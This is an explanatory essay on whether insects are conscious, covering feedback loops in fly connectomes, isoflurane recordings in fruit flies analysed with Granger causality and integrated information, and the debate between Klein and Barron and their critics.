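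Other loops involve the commands that leave the brain. In the larva, 37% of the neurons that run down to the nerve cord also make synapses in the brain. These neurons probably send the brain copies of their commands, known as efference copies. All the dopamine neurons of the learning centre receive signals from these descending neurons within five steps. This wiring would therefore let the larva's actions influence what it learns.

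Other neurons, called ascending neurons, run from the nerve cord back to the brain. Winding and colleagues found zigzags, in which a descending neuron activates or inhibits an ascending one, which then acts on a different descending neuron. In one zigzag, the first descending neuron makes the larva stop and the second makes it back up, a sequence larvae often perform. The team found no descending and ascending neurons that connect directly to each other in both directions. A zigzag is a loop only if the second descending neuron can influence the first, and the team had traced few of the ascending neurons outside one body segment.

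The adult female map can't settle this because it stops at the neck, where it cuts through 1,303 descending and 2,362 ascending neurons. The newer male map continues through the neck. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it in *Cell* in September as *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains about 166,700 neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date. Janelia, one of the institutions behind it, stresses that the connection through the neck is intact, so researchers can follow a route down to the cord and back within a single animal. The sensorimotor loop doesn't appear on any map of synapses because it passes through muscles and the outside world.

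### What the loops could be doing

Most of the two-way connections in the adult brain appear to control activity. The most common pair joins an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one. When the first becomes more active, it drives the second, which then quiets the first. Pairs of neurons that excite each other, and could keep a signal going between them, are rarer than expected given the mix of neurons.

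This resembles the loop between V2 and V1 in monkeys, which adjusts sensitivity and has no established link to experience. If most of the fly's reciprocal pairs work this way, the 13.8% figure is little evidence of whether the fly meets Lamme's condition. Longer loops, such as those through the 524 neurons into the optic lobes, would matter more.

But researchers can't determine from the map what any of these loops do. They predict from the images which chemical a neuron releases, then infer from the chemical whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. The predictions are right for about 94% of neurons, and some neurons release more than one chemical. Researchers use the number of synapses to estimate the strength of a connection, but two connections with the same number may differ in effect. The map also doesn't show how long a signal takes to travel around a loop, and timing was central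 to the monkey experiments.

A loop in the wiring diagram may not work as a loop in the living fly. The counts treat each neuron as a single point, as if a signal arriving anywhere in CT1 could leave by any of its outputs. But parts of some large fly neurons work fairly independently. If a signal enters one part of such a neuron and the loop's next connection leaves from another, little or no signal may get through.

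Other loops are missing altogether. The female map leaves out electrical synapses, which are too small to identify in its images. Many electrical synapses pass current in both directions, and each one that does would form a two-neuron loop by itself. Dopamine and other chemicals can also spread beyond the synapses and affect neurons with no visible connection to the cell that released them. The larva's dopamine neurons are among the most recurrent on its map, and they may influence more neurons than the map shows.

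Researchers can test whether a connection works by activating one neuron and watching another. Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018), in *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, did this for 70 pairs of cell types. They used light to stimulate the first type in each pair and imaged calcium, which indicates activity, in the second. This method can reveal actual influence between neurons, whereas a synapse map shows only that influence is possible, but it doesn't show when the fly normally uses the connection. A fly's wiring is essentially the same just before and just after an anaesthetic takes effect, so researchers need recordings from living flies to see which loops fall silent.

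## The fruit fly under anaesthetic

The anaesthetic gas isoflurane makes fruit flies stop responding at concentrations similar to those that work in humans. If consciousness depends on feedback, a drug that removes consciousness should weaken feedback, and the fly lets researchers test this in a brain without a cortex. In *Isoflurane Impairs Low-Frequency Feedback but Leaves High-Frequency Feedforward Connectivity Intact*, Cohen, van Swinderen and Tsuchiya (2018) compared recordings from 13 flies before and during anaesthesia and concluded that isoflurane mainly weakens slow signals running from the centre of the brain back towards the eye.

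### Recording from the eye to the central brain

The team reused recordings from *Local Versus Global Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Visual Processing* (Cohen, Zalucki and colleagues, 2016), which studied responses to flickering light. The original experimenters glued each fly by its back to a tungsten rod and stood it on a foam ball floating on air, so that it could walk on the spot. They then pushed a thin silicon probe through the left eye. The probe had 16 electrical contacts, 25 micrometres apart, and reached from the edge of the eye to the middle of the brain. Each contact picked up a local field potential, the combined voltage of many neurons around it.

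A hose blew either clean air or 0.6% isoflurane over the fly. To test whether the fly was responsive, the experimenters startled it with six puffs of air and measured its movements on video. Flies moved their legs and abdomens when awake, did not move at all under isoflurane, and responded again once the gas was gone.

Each round began with the puffs, followed by 18 seconds of rest, about four minutes of flickering light, another rest and more puffs. The experimenters then changed the gas and waited three minutes before the next round. For the 2018 study, Cohen and colleagues analysed only the 18 seconds before the flicker, because the brain's rhythmic response to the light would have distorted their estimates of which way signals travelled.

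The recording equipment could also distort the results, because it measured every contact against the same wire in the fly's thorax. If that wire picks up electrical activity, the activity appears in every recording and can look like communication between brain regions. *Assessing Granger Causality in Electrophysiological Data* (Trongnetrpunya, Nandi and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem, and *The Effect of Common Signals on Power, Coherence and Granger Causality* (Cohen and Tsuchiya, 2018) examined it in fly recordings. The team discarded the outermost contact, which lay just outside the eye, and then subtracted neighbouring contacts' signals from each other, a common remedy that cancels whatever the two share. This left 14 channels, of which the outer six correspond roughly to the optic lobe and the inner six to the central brain.

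### Which way the signals travel

The team used Granger causality to estimate the direction of influence. One signal Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other's future better than the other's own past does alone. Suppose you predict the voltage in an optic lobe channel from its own recent values, and your squared error averages 10. If adding the recent values of a central channel reduces the error to 8, the central channel Granger-causes the optic lobe channel with a strength of ln(10/8), or about 0.22. If adding them didn't help, the strength would be ln(10/10), or zero. The team used a version that gives a separate value for each frequency, so it can detect slow fluctuations travelling mainly one way and fast ones mainly the other.

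They calculated this in both directions for all 36 pairs of one outer and one inner channel. Influence from the optic lobe on the central brain counted as feedforward (FF), and influence from the central brain on the optic lobe as feedback (FB). Because the size and variability of both depend on the frequency, the team compared them with an asymmetry index:

(FF − FB) / (FF + FB)

The index is 1 if all the influence runs forward, −1 if it all runs back, and 0 if the two are equal. These invented values illustrate how it behaves:

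| | FF | FB | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fluctuations, awake | 2 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Slow fluctuations, anaesthetised | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast fluctuations, awake | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fast fluctuations, anaesthetised | 1.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

In this example, the drug halves slow feedforward influence but cuts slow feedback by two-thirds, so the slow index rises from −0.2 to 0. It halves fast influence in both directions, so the fast index stays at 0.2 even though half the influence has gone.

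The real flies followed the same pattern. While they were awake, feedback was stronger than feedforward influence between 0.1 and 5 Hz (cycles per second) and weaker between 10 and 45 Hz. Under isoflurane, both became weaker, and feedback was no longer stronger at low frequencies. Feedforward influence was still stronger at high frequencies.

Under isoflurane, high-frequency feedforward connectivity kept only its lead over feedback, although Cohen and colleagues call it "intact" in their title. They also measured coherence, which is how consistently two signals vary together at a given frequency. Under the drug, the coherence between outer and inner channels at high frequencies was no greater than they would expect from unrelated signals, so the drug may have removed most of the fast communication in both directions.

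A fly's heartbeat can produce a rhythm of 2 to 4 Hz in the central channels, in the middle of the feedback band. But the low-frequency result barely changed when the team left out three flies whose recordings might have contained a heartbeat. The exact limits of the band are less certain, because the team cut the recordings into segments of 2.25 seconds, less than a quarter of one cycle at 0.1 Hz, and their method blurs together frequencies about 2 Hz apart.

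Cohen and colleagues note that feedback also uses lower frequencies than feedforward signals in monkeys and humans. They explain this with predictive coding, the idea that later stages send predictions back and earlier stages send forward whatever the predictions missed. Predictions draw on experience gathered over time, so they should change more slowly than the input. But the frequencies themselves differ between species. In monkeys, feedback mainly uses the alpha and beta bands, roughly 8 to 30 Hz, and most of that range falls within the feedforward band in flies.

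### Integrated information in the same flies

In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal*, Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used the same 18-second recordings to estimate Φ. Φ is integrated information theory's measure of how far a system's cause-effect structure exceeds that of its separated parts. They kept the outermost contact, which gave them 15 channels, and proceeded in four steps.

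1. They reduced each channel to "on" or "off" at every millisecond, depending on whether its voltage was above or below its median for that segment.
2. They picked four channels, which together can be in 16 states, such as on-off-off-on. For each state, they counted how often each channel was on four milliseconds later.
3. They divided the four channels into two groups and replaced the influence of one group on the other with random noise. They then calculated how much this changed what the present state implies about past and future states.
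4. They repeated this for every possible cut and kept the one that made the least difference. The size of that difference is Φ.

They did this for all 1,365 ways of choosing four channels from 15. Larger sets would have taken too long because the number of possible cuts grows quickly with the number of channels.

A system with only feedforward connections has a Φ of zero, because one of the possible cuts would remove only return connections, and it has none. The awake flies had values above zero, so if the estimate is sound, influence ran both ways. Isoflurane reduced Φ in 12 of the 13 flies, by about 0.012 on average. Φ has no familiar unit, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret, and its consistency across flies is better evidence.

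Φ was slightly higher near the eye than in the centre of the brain, although Leung and colleagues had expected the opposite because the senses converge in the centre. One possible explanation is that the optic lobes have many loops of their own, as the wiring diagram also indicates. Alternatively, each central contact may have picked up signals from several small structures that partly cancelled each other out. Isoflurane lowered Φ throughout the brain and affected the central channels more, even though they started from a lower level.

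Lamme's theory concerns local feedback, so the Φ values near the eye are the most relevant to it. But Φ doesn't distinguish loops that organise a visual scene from loops that only adjust sensitivity.

Estimating Φ from any recording also poses a problem. According to the theory, you should put the system into each of its possible states and see what follows, but Leung and colleagues could only observe the states that happened to occur. They give the example of two flies exposed to the same stimulus. Activity in one brain would predict activity in the other, so the calculation might treat the two flies as one integrated system. An unrecorded neuron that drives two channels within a single fly could have the same effect.

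The choice of a four-millisecond step is also partly arbitrary. The theory requires the timescale at which Φ is highest, but a full search for it wasn't feasible in the 2021 study, which found the same trends with steps of two and six milliseconds. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* (Leung and Tsuchiya, 2022) examines the question of timescale separately.

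### Would the results hold in other flies?

The two analyses don't independently confirm each other, because they use the same 13 flies and the same few seconds of recording. Leung, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) give a reason to be cautious about this overlap in *Wakefulness can be distinguished from general anesthesia and sleep in flies*. They calculated thousands of statistical features of single channels and looked for features that distinguished waking from anaesthesia in the original flies, and waking from anaesthesia or sleep in 49 new flies.

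Only 47 features worked in every group, all in the deepest channel, and their average accuracy was about 60 to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Many others changed in a consistent direction within each fly, but their typical values differed too much between experiments for them to work in every group. The study didn't test Granger causality or Φ, so it isn't direct evidence against the feedback result, but it makes repeating the feedback test in new flies more important.

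Most of the 47 features measured autocorrelation, or how closely a signal resembles its own past. The resemblance lasted longer in awake flies. Loops that keep activity going could cause this, but so could slow processes within individual neurons, so it isn't specific evidence of feedback between regions.

### Feedback loss in mammals and humans

Kordas describes a similar change in 18 surgical patients. Before the operation, influence from frontal to parietal areas was stronger than influence in the opposite direction. Propofol or sevoflurane weakened this feedback and reduced the difference, and the original pattern returned when the patients became responsive again. *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity Is a Neurophysiologic Correlate* presents such a loss of feedback as a possible way to monitor anaesthesia during surgery. The fly analysis compared only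 the periods before and during isoflurane, so it doesn't show whether the flies' feedback recovered when they started moving again.

Experiments on rodents give better evidence that the drug affects feedback pathways. In one study that Kordas reviews, researchers used light to separately activate four kinds of connection into the mouse cortex. Isoflurane weakened responses to feedback from other cortical areas more than responses to feedforward signals or to either kind of input from the thalamus. In another, a dose strong enough to stop animals from righting themselves left responses to sound in the auditory cortex unchanged or stronger, but signals reaching the same area from the visual system became much weaker.

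Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that some human studies have found conflicting results, and that a loss of feedback can have another cause. In ferrets, for example, the feedback from the prefrontal cortex to V1 may have weakened because the prefrontal cortex was less active. The same could be true of flies. Isoflurane reduced low-frequency activity more in the central brain than in the optic lobes, so the drug may have made the source of the feedback less active without damaging the pathway. Flies also lack one of the clearest signs of anaesthesia in mammals, an increase in slow waves below about 4 Hz.

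Ketamine poses a more serious problem for treating a loss of feedback as a sign of unconsciousness. In surgical patients, it weakened feedback from frontal to parietal areas, much as propofol and sevoflurane did, but left feedforward influence relatively intact. Yet in other studies, people given ketamine became unresponsive but could report vivid experiences afterwards. The doses and circumstances differed, so the two groups may not have been in the same state. But the results suggest that this kind of feedback may have more to do with responding to the outside world than with having experiences.

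Lamme could reply that ketamine disrupts frontal-to-parietal feedback but leaves intact the local feedback that his theory needs. But then the findings in surgical patients would provide little support for his theory. The measurements in flies are somewhat closer to what he has in mind, since they concern feedback into the visual system.

### From a still fly to an unconscious one

Leung and colleagues say they can't be sure that flies are conscious, and anaesthesia can't show whether they are. Isoflurane makes all animals unresponsive, so it would immobilise even a fly that had never experienced anything. At most, the experiments could show that if flies are conscious while awake, they lose feedback when they lose consciousness.

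Even that assumes the inert flies were unconscious. Anaesthetists often paralyse a patient's muscles during surgery, but they can keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm with a tight cuff and then ask the patient to move that hand. Kordas cites a review of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients moved the hand when asked under general anaesthesia. Most of the studies were of low quality, and following a command doesn't prove that someone is conscious. Still, a patient who seems unresponsive may be able to process speech.

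The experimenters didn't give the flies a paralysing drug, so the flies' stillness is more informative. Their brain activity also changed, especially in the centre of the brain, so isoflurane didn't just disable their legs. Kordas groups isoflurane with propofol in humans. In a direct comparison, people given propofol didn't report the long, vivid experiences that people reported after ketamine. If the comparison carries over to flies, unconsciousness is the more plausible explanation, though a fly can't report afterwards whether it experienced anything.

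As in mammals, the drug has other effects that could explain the loss of responsiveness. It interferes with the proteins that neurons use to release their chemical signals, and flies with mutations in one of these proteins, syntaxin, respond to the drug differently. *General anesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures* (Munoz, Leung and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the activity recorded in a single channel becomes less complex under anaesthesia.

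A general weakening of signals would leave the asymmetry index unchanged, but the index rose at low frequencies. Some aspect of slow feedback, perhaps only the activity at its source, was therefore especially vulnerable to the anaesthetic. This doesn't show that the fly stopped responding because it lost that feedback.

The flickering-light experiment gives another reason to doubt that isoflurane spares feedforward signals. The lights flickered at 13 or 17 Hz, within the band where feedforward influence had remained stronger than feedback. Under isoflurane, the brain's response at the flicker frequency weakened, particularly in the centre. Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2016 paper that the drug may have impaired transmission from the optic lobes.

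Isoflurane also strengthened some responses, increasing activity at twice the flicker frequency in the optic lobe on the same side as the light. The fly's visual system has separate pathways for light switching on and light switching off. If the two respond symmetrically, their effects at twice the frequency cancel out. A simple model in which isoflurane upsets this balance reproduces the increase without any change in feedback from the central brain.

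### What the recordings can't resolve

A field potential combines the activity of many neurons, so the recording doesn't show whether the return neurons on the wiring diagram or their neighbours carried the feedback. Granger causality can also suggest feedback where there is none. If a third region sends the same signal to the central brain first and to the optic lobe slightly later, activity in the central brain will help to predict activity in the optic lobe, even if the central brain has no effect on the optic lobe.

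The team ruled out some simpler errors. They scrambled the timing of the signals while preserving their strength at each frequency, then recalculated the Granger values. The scrambled data showed almost no difference between feedforward and feedback, so the method wasn't biased towards one direction. Subtracting the signals of neighbouring contacts also removed any signal that reached both at the same moment. Neither step rules out a signal from a third region that arrives at different times.

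Cohen and colleagues define feedback purely by anatomy, as influence from the centre towards the eye. This definition is reasonable and agrees with the wiring diagram. But the flies had no task and weren't looking at anything the experimenters controlled, so Cohen and colleagues don't claim that the signals carried expectations, attention or anything else about a visual scene.

The timing fits a general influence on alertness at least as well. One cycle takes 200 milliseconds at 5 Hz and a second at 1 Hz. Even in the much larger brains of monkeys, the figure-ground signal took only about 100 milliseconds. If the fly's optic lobes receive feedback that helps them pick out objects, that feedback may well be faster than the signals that isoflurane affected most.

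### Silencing the feedback neurons

A more direct test would switch off the feedback neurons in an awake fly and leave the rest of its brain alone. Geneticists can make selected fly neurons stop releasing their chemical signals when the temperature rises. They could do this to neurons that run from the central brain into the optic lobes and, in a comparison group of flies, to a similar number of neurons that run the other way.

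The measurement should be checked first. If silencing the return neurons reduces low-frequency Granger causality from the centre towards the eye, that would be good evidence that the measure tracks real feedback. If it doesn't, the signal in the 2018 study probably had another source, such as a shared input to both regions.

The fly's behaviour would then indicate what the feedback is for. If the fly became inert while the rest of its brain stayed active, that would suggest that losing this feedback can account for the effect of isoflurane. If it still walked and jumped at a puff of air, the drug must immobilise flies in some other way. Such a fly might still fail to distinguish an object from a background with the same texture, which would fit the role Lamme gives to feedback in vision.

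Researchers could also try the reverse, by reactivating the feedback neurons while the fly is still under isoflurane. Kordas describes two experiments on mammals that show why the result is hard to predict. Stimulating the central thalamus of anaesthetised macaques restored wakeful behaviour. But when researchers reactivated neurons in one hemisphere of the mouse cortex, steady firing replaced the slow waves there and the mouse remained unresponsive.

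## The navigating bee and the argument from its brain

The isoflurane experiments suggest that a fly's feedback can weaken, but they don't show what feedback does in an awake fly. Its role is clearer in movement. An insect that walks or flies has to use feedback to work out which changes in its senses come from its own actions. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argue that a brain that solves this problem in the right way can have experiences, and that insect brains solve it that way.

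### Telling self-motion from a moving world

Flies and humans both steady the image on their retinas by following a rotating scene with their head or eyes. If a gust turns a fly to the left, the scene sweeps to the right across its eyes, and this reflex turns the fly back to the right. But the scene also sweeps to the right when the fly turns left on purpose. If the reflex responded in the same way, it would oppose every deliberate turn. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described this problem in 1950. *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system* (Kim, Fenk and colleagues, 2016) explains their solution, in which a copy of the turning command, called an efference copy, silences the reflex while the animal changes its gaze.

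A more precise version uses the copy to predict how fast the scene should move. Suppose a fly starts a left turn at 50 degrees a second, so the scene should sweep to the right at 50 degrees a second. Its eyes register 70. Then

external motion = sensed motion − predicted motion = 70 − 50 = 20 degrees a second.

The reflex should correct those 20 degrees a second and leave the other 50 alone.

The subtraction doesn't show whether the extra motion came from a gust turning the fly faster than it intended or from the scenery moving. Another sense can distinguish the two, because flies have a pair of small organs behind their wings that detect rotation. If these register 70 degrees a second, a gust caused the extra motion, and if they register 50, the scenery moved. Klein and Barron (2016), in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, therefore think that an active animal does better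 to solve the problem once, in a model that combines its senses, than to solve it separately for each sense.

Experimenters can look for the copy by fixing a fly in place. *Figure–ground discrimination behavior in Drosophila*, a 2014 study of head movements, notes that a tethered fly's attempts to steer don't change what it sees, unless the display is set up to respond. If a visual neuron's activity changes just as the fly tries to turn, then the view can't be the cause. Kim and colleagues recorded from nine neurons that drive the steadying reflex while tethered flies made rapid turns in flight. These neurons received turn-related signals whose strength varied systematically between neurons, so the fly does something more selective than switching off its vision during a turn. *Eyes Matched to the Prize*, a 2018 review, credits Kim's work with the first evidence of an efference copy in fruit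 flies.

However, nobody had traced the whole loop. In 2022, *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* reported that it was still unclear which neurons carry the copy to three of the nine cells. While the source is unknown, it's hard to rule out that part of the signal comes from sensors on the beating wings rather than from the command.

Flies can discount some of the visual effects of their own movement without using a copy of the motor command. *Visual and motor signatures of locomotion dynamically shape a population code* (2022) reports an experiment in which the picture in front of a fly shifted as though the fly had turned rapidly. Several groups of neurons that detect small objects responded less, while three other groups responded as before. The shift in the picture was enough to cause this, so a circuit could do it by detecting that the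 whole scene is sweeping past. An insect's ability to ignore the effects of its own movement therefore doesn't prove that it uses feedback from its motor system.

### A compass made of a loop

To steer a course, an insect also has to keep track of which way it is facing. Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman showed how the central complex does this in flies walking in place inside a virtual scene. Cells called compass neurons send branches into the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped part of the central complex. Only one stretch of the doughnut is active at any moment. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017) describes how this "bump" of activity moves around the doughnut as the fly turns, even in darkness. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* (2024) reports that the bump also stays in place when the fly stops moving.

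Many sensory neurons go quiet soon after their stimulus ends, but the bump persists. The usual explanation is that the compass neurons form a ring attractor, a network that *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017) describes in theory and simulates. A simplified version has eight groups of neurons in a ring, each representing 45 degrees of heading.

1. **Holding a heading.** The active group excites itself and its nearest neighbours. It also drives neurons that inhibit the whole ring. Excitation wins near the bump and inhibition wins everywhere else, so the bump survives without any outside input.
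2. **Updating it.** Each group has two partners, one for left turns and one for right turns. A partner receives signals from its own group and sends signals back to the next group around the ring. When the fly turns right, the right-turn partners become more active, and the one connected to the bump pushes it along.
3. **Correcting it.** When a landmark comes into view, signals from the eyes pull the bump to the position that matches it.

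If the fly turns right at 90 degrees a second for one second in the dark, the bump should move two places. But if the turning signal is 10% too weak, the bump will be 9 degrees off, and it will stay wrong until the fly sees a landmark. Efference copies are one likely source of the turning signal.

The fly's wiring diagram does not show what most loops are for, so this one is unusually informative. Mammals have neurons that respond similarly to heading, but they are spread over several brain regions, and nobody has measured the pattern of connections between them. In the fly, both the wiring and the activity fit the model. The loop is physical, because the cells act on one another directly, and its function is to preserve information that the senses no longer supply.

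An insect that knows its heading and how far it has moved can work out the way home, a process called path integration. If it covers a distance *d* at a heading *θ*, measured clockwise from north, then

distance east of the nest = the sum of *d* sin *θ* over all stretches of the journey

distance north of the nest = the sum of *d* cos *θ* over all stretches.

For example, a bee that flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north is √(300² + 400²) = 500 metres from its hive, which lies about 37 degrees west of south. The bee can fly straight there without retracing its route.

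Fruit flies seem to do this on a small scale when they search around a spot where they have found food. *From Photons to Behaviors* (2022) links this search to path integration and several parts of the central complex. The compass recordings come from flies, so applying them to bees assumes that the two have similar brains. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) notes that the compass neurons form a ring in flies but an arc in bees and locusts.

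### From the human midbrain to the insect brain

A compass holds only one number, but Klein and Barron's argument concerns a larger system that includes one. The argument has five premises, and they first set it out in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016).

1. In humans, the capacity to have any experience at all depends on the midbrain and other structures beneath the cortex. The cortex mainly affects what people experience.
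2. These structures support experience by combining information about the surroundings, the body's position, its needs and its past into a single model of the animal in space. The animal uses the model to choose what to do next.
3. The model depends on feedback. Information about the animal's own movement corrects what it senses, and the action it chooses changes what it looks for next.
4. The insect brain does the same job with different parts.
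5. If two brains do this job in the same way, both have the capacity for experience, whatever their parts are.

They conclude that insects have the capacity for experience.

The second premise is about an integrated model, and the third is about feedback. Klein and Barron don't think feedback or integration is enough without the right contents, and they explicitly disagree with Tononi's view that integration itself is what matters. They think experience requires a continuing exchange between perception, bodily needs, memory and movement.

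Klein and Barron take their account of the midbrain from the neuroscientist Björn Merker. He argued that damage to the cortex can remove particular kinds of experience, but that consciousness as a whole doesn't reliably depend on any part of the cortex. Damage to the midbrain has much more general effects. Klein and Barron add that many general anaesthetics act mainly below the cortex, and that activity in those regions returns when people wake from anaesthesia or emerge from a coma. The anaesthetic studies that Kordas reviewed also found large effects within the cortex, so this part of their evidence is less decisive than it sounds.

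For the fourth premise, they match parts of the two kinds of brain by function:

| Function | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body among the things around it | Superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Learning from experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Tracking needs such as hunger | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of modulatory neurons |
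| Settling competition between possible actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, the large region that connects the others |

The insect and vertebrate structures correspond less closely than the table suggests. Klein and Barron cite a proposal that the central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia descend from the same ancestral structure. This would strengthen the case for an ancient shared system, but their own comparison pairs the central complex with a different part of the vertebrate brain.

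They don't think the small size of insect brains is a problem, as long as the brain has enough neurons for the right organisation. One part of the human reward system, the nucleus accumbens, is bigger than a whole honeybee brain, but a few widely branching neurons do a similar job in the bee.

Merker himself had excluded insects. He relied on a 1989 description, inspired by a walking robot, in which the insect's head collects sensory information but separate centres along the body choose the actions. Klein and Barron consider this description outdated because small injuries near the central complex can leave an insect unable to start actions of its own, even though the centres along its body are intact.

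### Why the worm falls below the line

Their theory excludes many animals. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt prey, but each sense organ steers nearby muscles on its own, and no central system brings the information together.

The nematode *C. elegans* is a harder case. Its nervous system is centralised, combines several senses and can learn. But Klein and Barron say it has no spatial senses, so it can't tell where things are in relation to its body. Hungry worms move around more and spread out at random, whereas hungry ants go back to places where they found food before, even if they can't sense any food there now.

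Their theory therefore has no trouble with the worm's higher reciprocity, because it doesn't depend on how many loops an animal has.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, look at how information flows through a brain as a whole. They propose five major changes during the evolution of nervous systems:

- **Decentralised** systems, such as a hydra's net of nerves, coordinate the body through local interactions.
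- **Centralised** systems, such as those of nematodes and flatworms, bring the senses together in a brain. Information mostly flows forward from there to the muscles.
- **Recurrent** systems, such as insect brains, send information around loops between sensory and motor regions before and during an action.
- **Laminated** systems, which vertebrates and cephalopods have, run several recurrent systems in parallel and let them interact.
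- **Reflective** systems, such as the human brain, can represent and change how they control their own processing.

The worm has recurrent connections too, but Barron and colleagues classify it by the overall flow of information, which runs mostly forward. Loops let insects cancel the effects of their own movement and make simple predictions about the results of their actions. Loops can also keep information active after a stimulus ends, which matters for learning.

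They suggest that recurrence first spread because it saved energy. A circuit that can process a signal several times needs fewer neurons than one with a separate layer for each step. The first animals with recurrent circuits may have gained no new abilities, although their descendants could evolve them.

That possibility bears on a question Lamme's theory leaves open, which is whether consciousness depends on the loop itself or only on its function. The first loops might have made an animal conscious without changing its behaviour if the loop itself matters, but they made no difference to whether it was conscious if only the function does. Barron and colleagues don't choose between these views, since their paper is about cognition. They observe that a stored-program computer can modify its own program, which is the defining ability of a reflective system. Their five kinds of system are therefore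 not a scale of consciousness, on which computers would rank near the top.

### Is the midbrain enough?

Many scientists reject the first step of the argument. In *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience*, Key, Arlinghaus and Browman (2016) question whether the midbrain is sufficient for experience and whether it builds a combined representation of the senses that drives behaviour.

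In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), Key's group expanded on the criticism. If the superior colliculus were necessary for conscious vision, removing it should leave an animal blind, but in rodents and primates removing it has only modest effects on vision. By contrast, damage to V1 can blind a person, and damage to some later areas removes the experience of colour.

They are also unconvinced by Merker's evidence that people can be conscious without a cortex. He spent time with five children born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cortex is missing, and described how they responded to events around them. But such children often keep some of their cortex, and Merker didn't measure how much these five had left or test their senses systematically. Unconscious animals and people also respond to some stimuli.

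Klein and Barron's answer relies on their distinction between being able to have experiences and having a particular kind of experience. In *Insect Consciousness: Commitments, Conflicts and Consequences* (2016), their reply to an earlier round of commentaries, they agree that the cortex shapes what people experience, so they aren't surprised that damage to the visual cortex removes visual experience. They also warn against comparing an animal that has lost its cortex with one that never had one, because in mammals the cortex may have taken over functions that older parts of the brain used to perform.

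This answers the point about V1, since a blind person is still conscious. It's a weaker answer to the point about the superior colliculus, which is supposed to contain much of the model of the animal in space. If removing the superior colliculus has modest effects, then either other regions also maintain the model or the capacity for experience doesn't depend on the model as closely as it must for the argument to work. Klein and Barron accept that it's debatable which parts of the midbrain matter most, but the comparison with the central complex is weaker if the superior colliculus isn't one of them.

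*The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020) describes their case as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory. Better recordings from insects can strengthen the analogy, but they can't show that the theory is right about humans.

### Two layers of prediction

Key's group also proposes a different requirement, which insects would fail. They think a brain has an experience only if it is aware of its own sensory processing, and that this awareness depends on prediction. Their scheme has three levels, and pain is their main example.

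1. A sensory pathway turns a stimulus, *S*, into a response, *R*. The brain can detect and recognise a burn at this level without feeling it.
2. A second circuit receives a copy of *S* and predicts *R*. This is a forward model, a circuit that has learnt how inputs lead to outputs. A comparator subtracts the prediction from the real response, and the circuit uses the error to improve.
3. A third circuit predicts the output of the second. It also receives information from the rest of the brain and broadcasts its prediction widely. Conscious awareness arises at this level.

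Suppose a burn produces a response of 8 in the pathway. The first forward model predicted 6, so its error is 2. The second model predicted that the first model's output would be 5, so its error is 1. Each model uses its error to adjust, and its prediction also feeds back to influence the level below. The scheme therefore contains a great deal of feedback, but a system needs more than feedback to satisfy it.

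The fly's efference copy wouldn't satisfy it either. In the turning example, the fly predicts 50 degrees a second, senses 70 and is left with an error of 20, which requires only one forward model. Key's group notes that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, uses such models too, and that people can be conscious without it. They conclude that fruit flies lack the connections needed for the extra level, at least in the circuits that respond to harmful stimuli, and so can't feel pain.

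They describe this as support for the default assumption that insects have no experiences, not as proof, and acknowledge that both their model and the available knowledge of insect brains may be incomplete. Researchers have since published much more complete wiring diagrams and could now use them to search the whole nervous system for the missing connections. They would also need recordings of neural activity, because a wiring diagram can't show that one circuit is predicting another.

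The bigger weakness is the reason for requiring a second forward model. Key's group argues that layered models predict faster and more accurately than a single one. That would explain why a brain might evolve them, but not why pain should begin at the second model rather than the first. Critics find the same gap between function and feeling in Klein and Barron's theory.

Klein and Barron were responding to an earlier version of this idea, in which Key required "observer" networks that represent the brain's own sensory processing. They thought this came close to putting a little spectator inside the brain. They also argued that if such representations are just statistical summaries of sensory data, or recurrent networks, then insects have them. That argument doesn't show that insects meet the later, stricter requirement, since a return connection can exist without two layers of prediction.

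The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Klein and Barron object to the rule that scientists should explain behaviour without consciousness whenever they can. The usual justification is that simpler mental processes make better explanations than advanced ones. But if consciousness is ancient and widespread, it isn't an advanced process, so applying the rule to insects assumes the answer.

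### Finding the way without a map

Holk Cruse and Malte Schilling, who study insect movement and build robots based on it, dispute the fourth premise in *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016). They agree that insects navigate far better than nematodes but deny that insects need an integrated model to do it. In their account, an ant stores the direction and distance to a feeding site and separately remembers which way to go when it sees a particular view. Each memory can steer the ant without being combined with the others in a map.

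The difference would show if an ant on its way home were moved 50 metres to the side. If it had only a stored direction and distance, it would run parallel to its proper route and miss the nest by 50 metres, whereas an ant with a map and a familiar landmark could work out a new route. An ant that missed the nest but then recognised a nearby view could still get home by using one memory after another.

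Klein and Barron use "model" in a weaker sense. For them, it is enough that the insect combines the relevant information while it moves, even if it has no stored map to consult at other times. The compass recordings support them, because vision and self-motion both act on a single bump. The recordings are good evidence that insects integrate information about their heading, but the argument requires insects to combine their heading, needs, memories and the positions of objects in one model, and the recordings aren't evidence of that.

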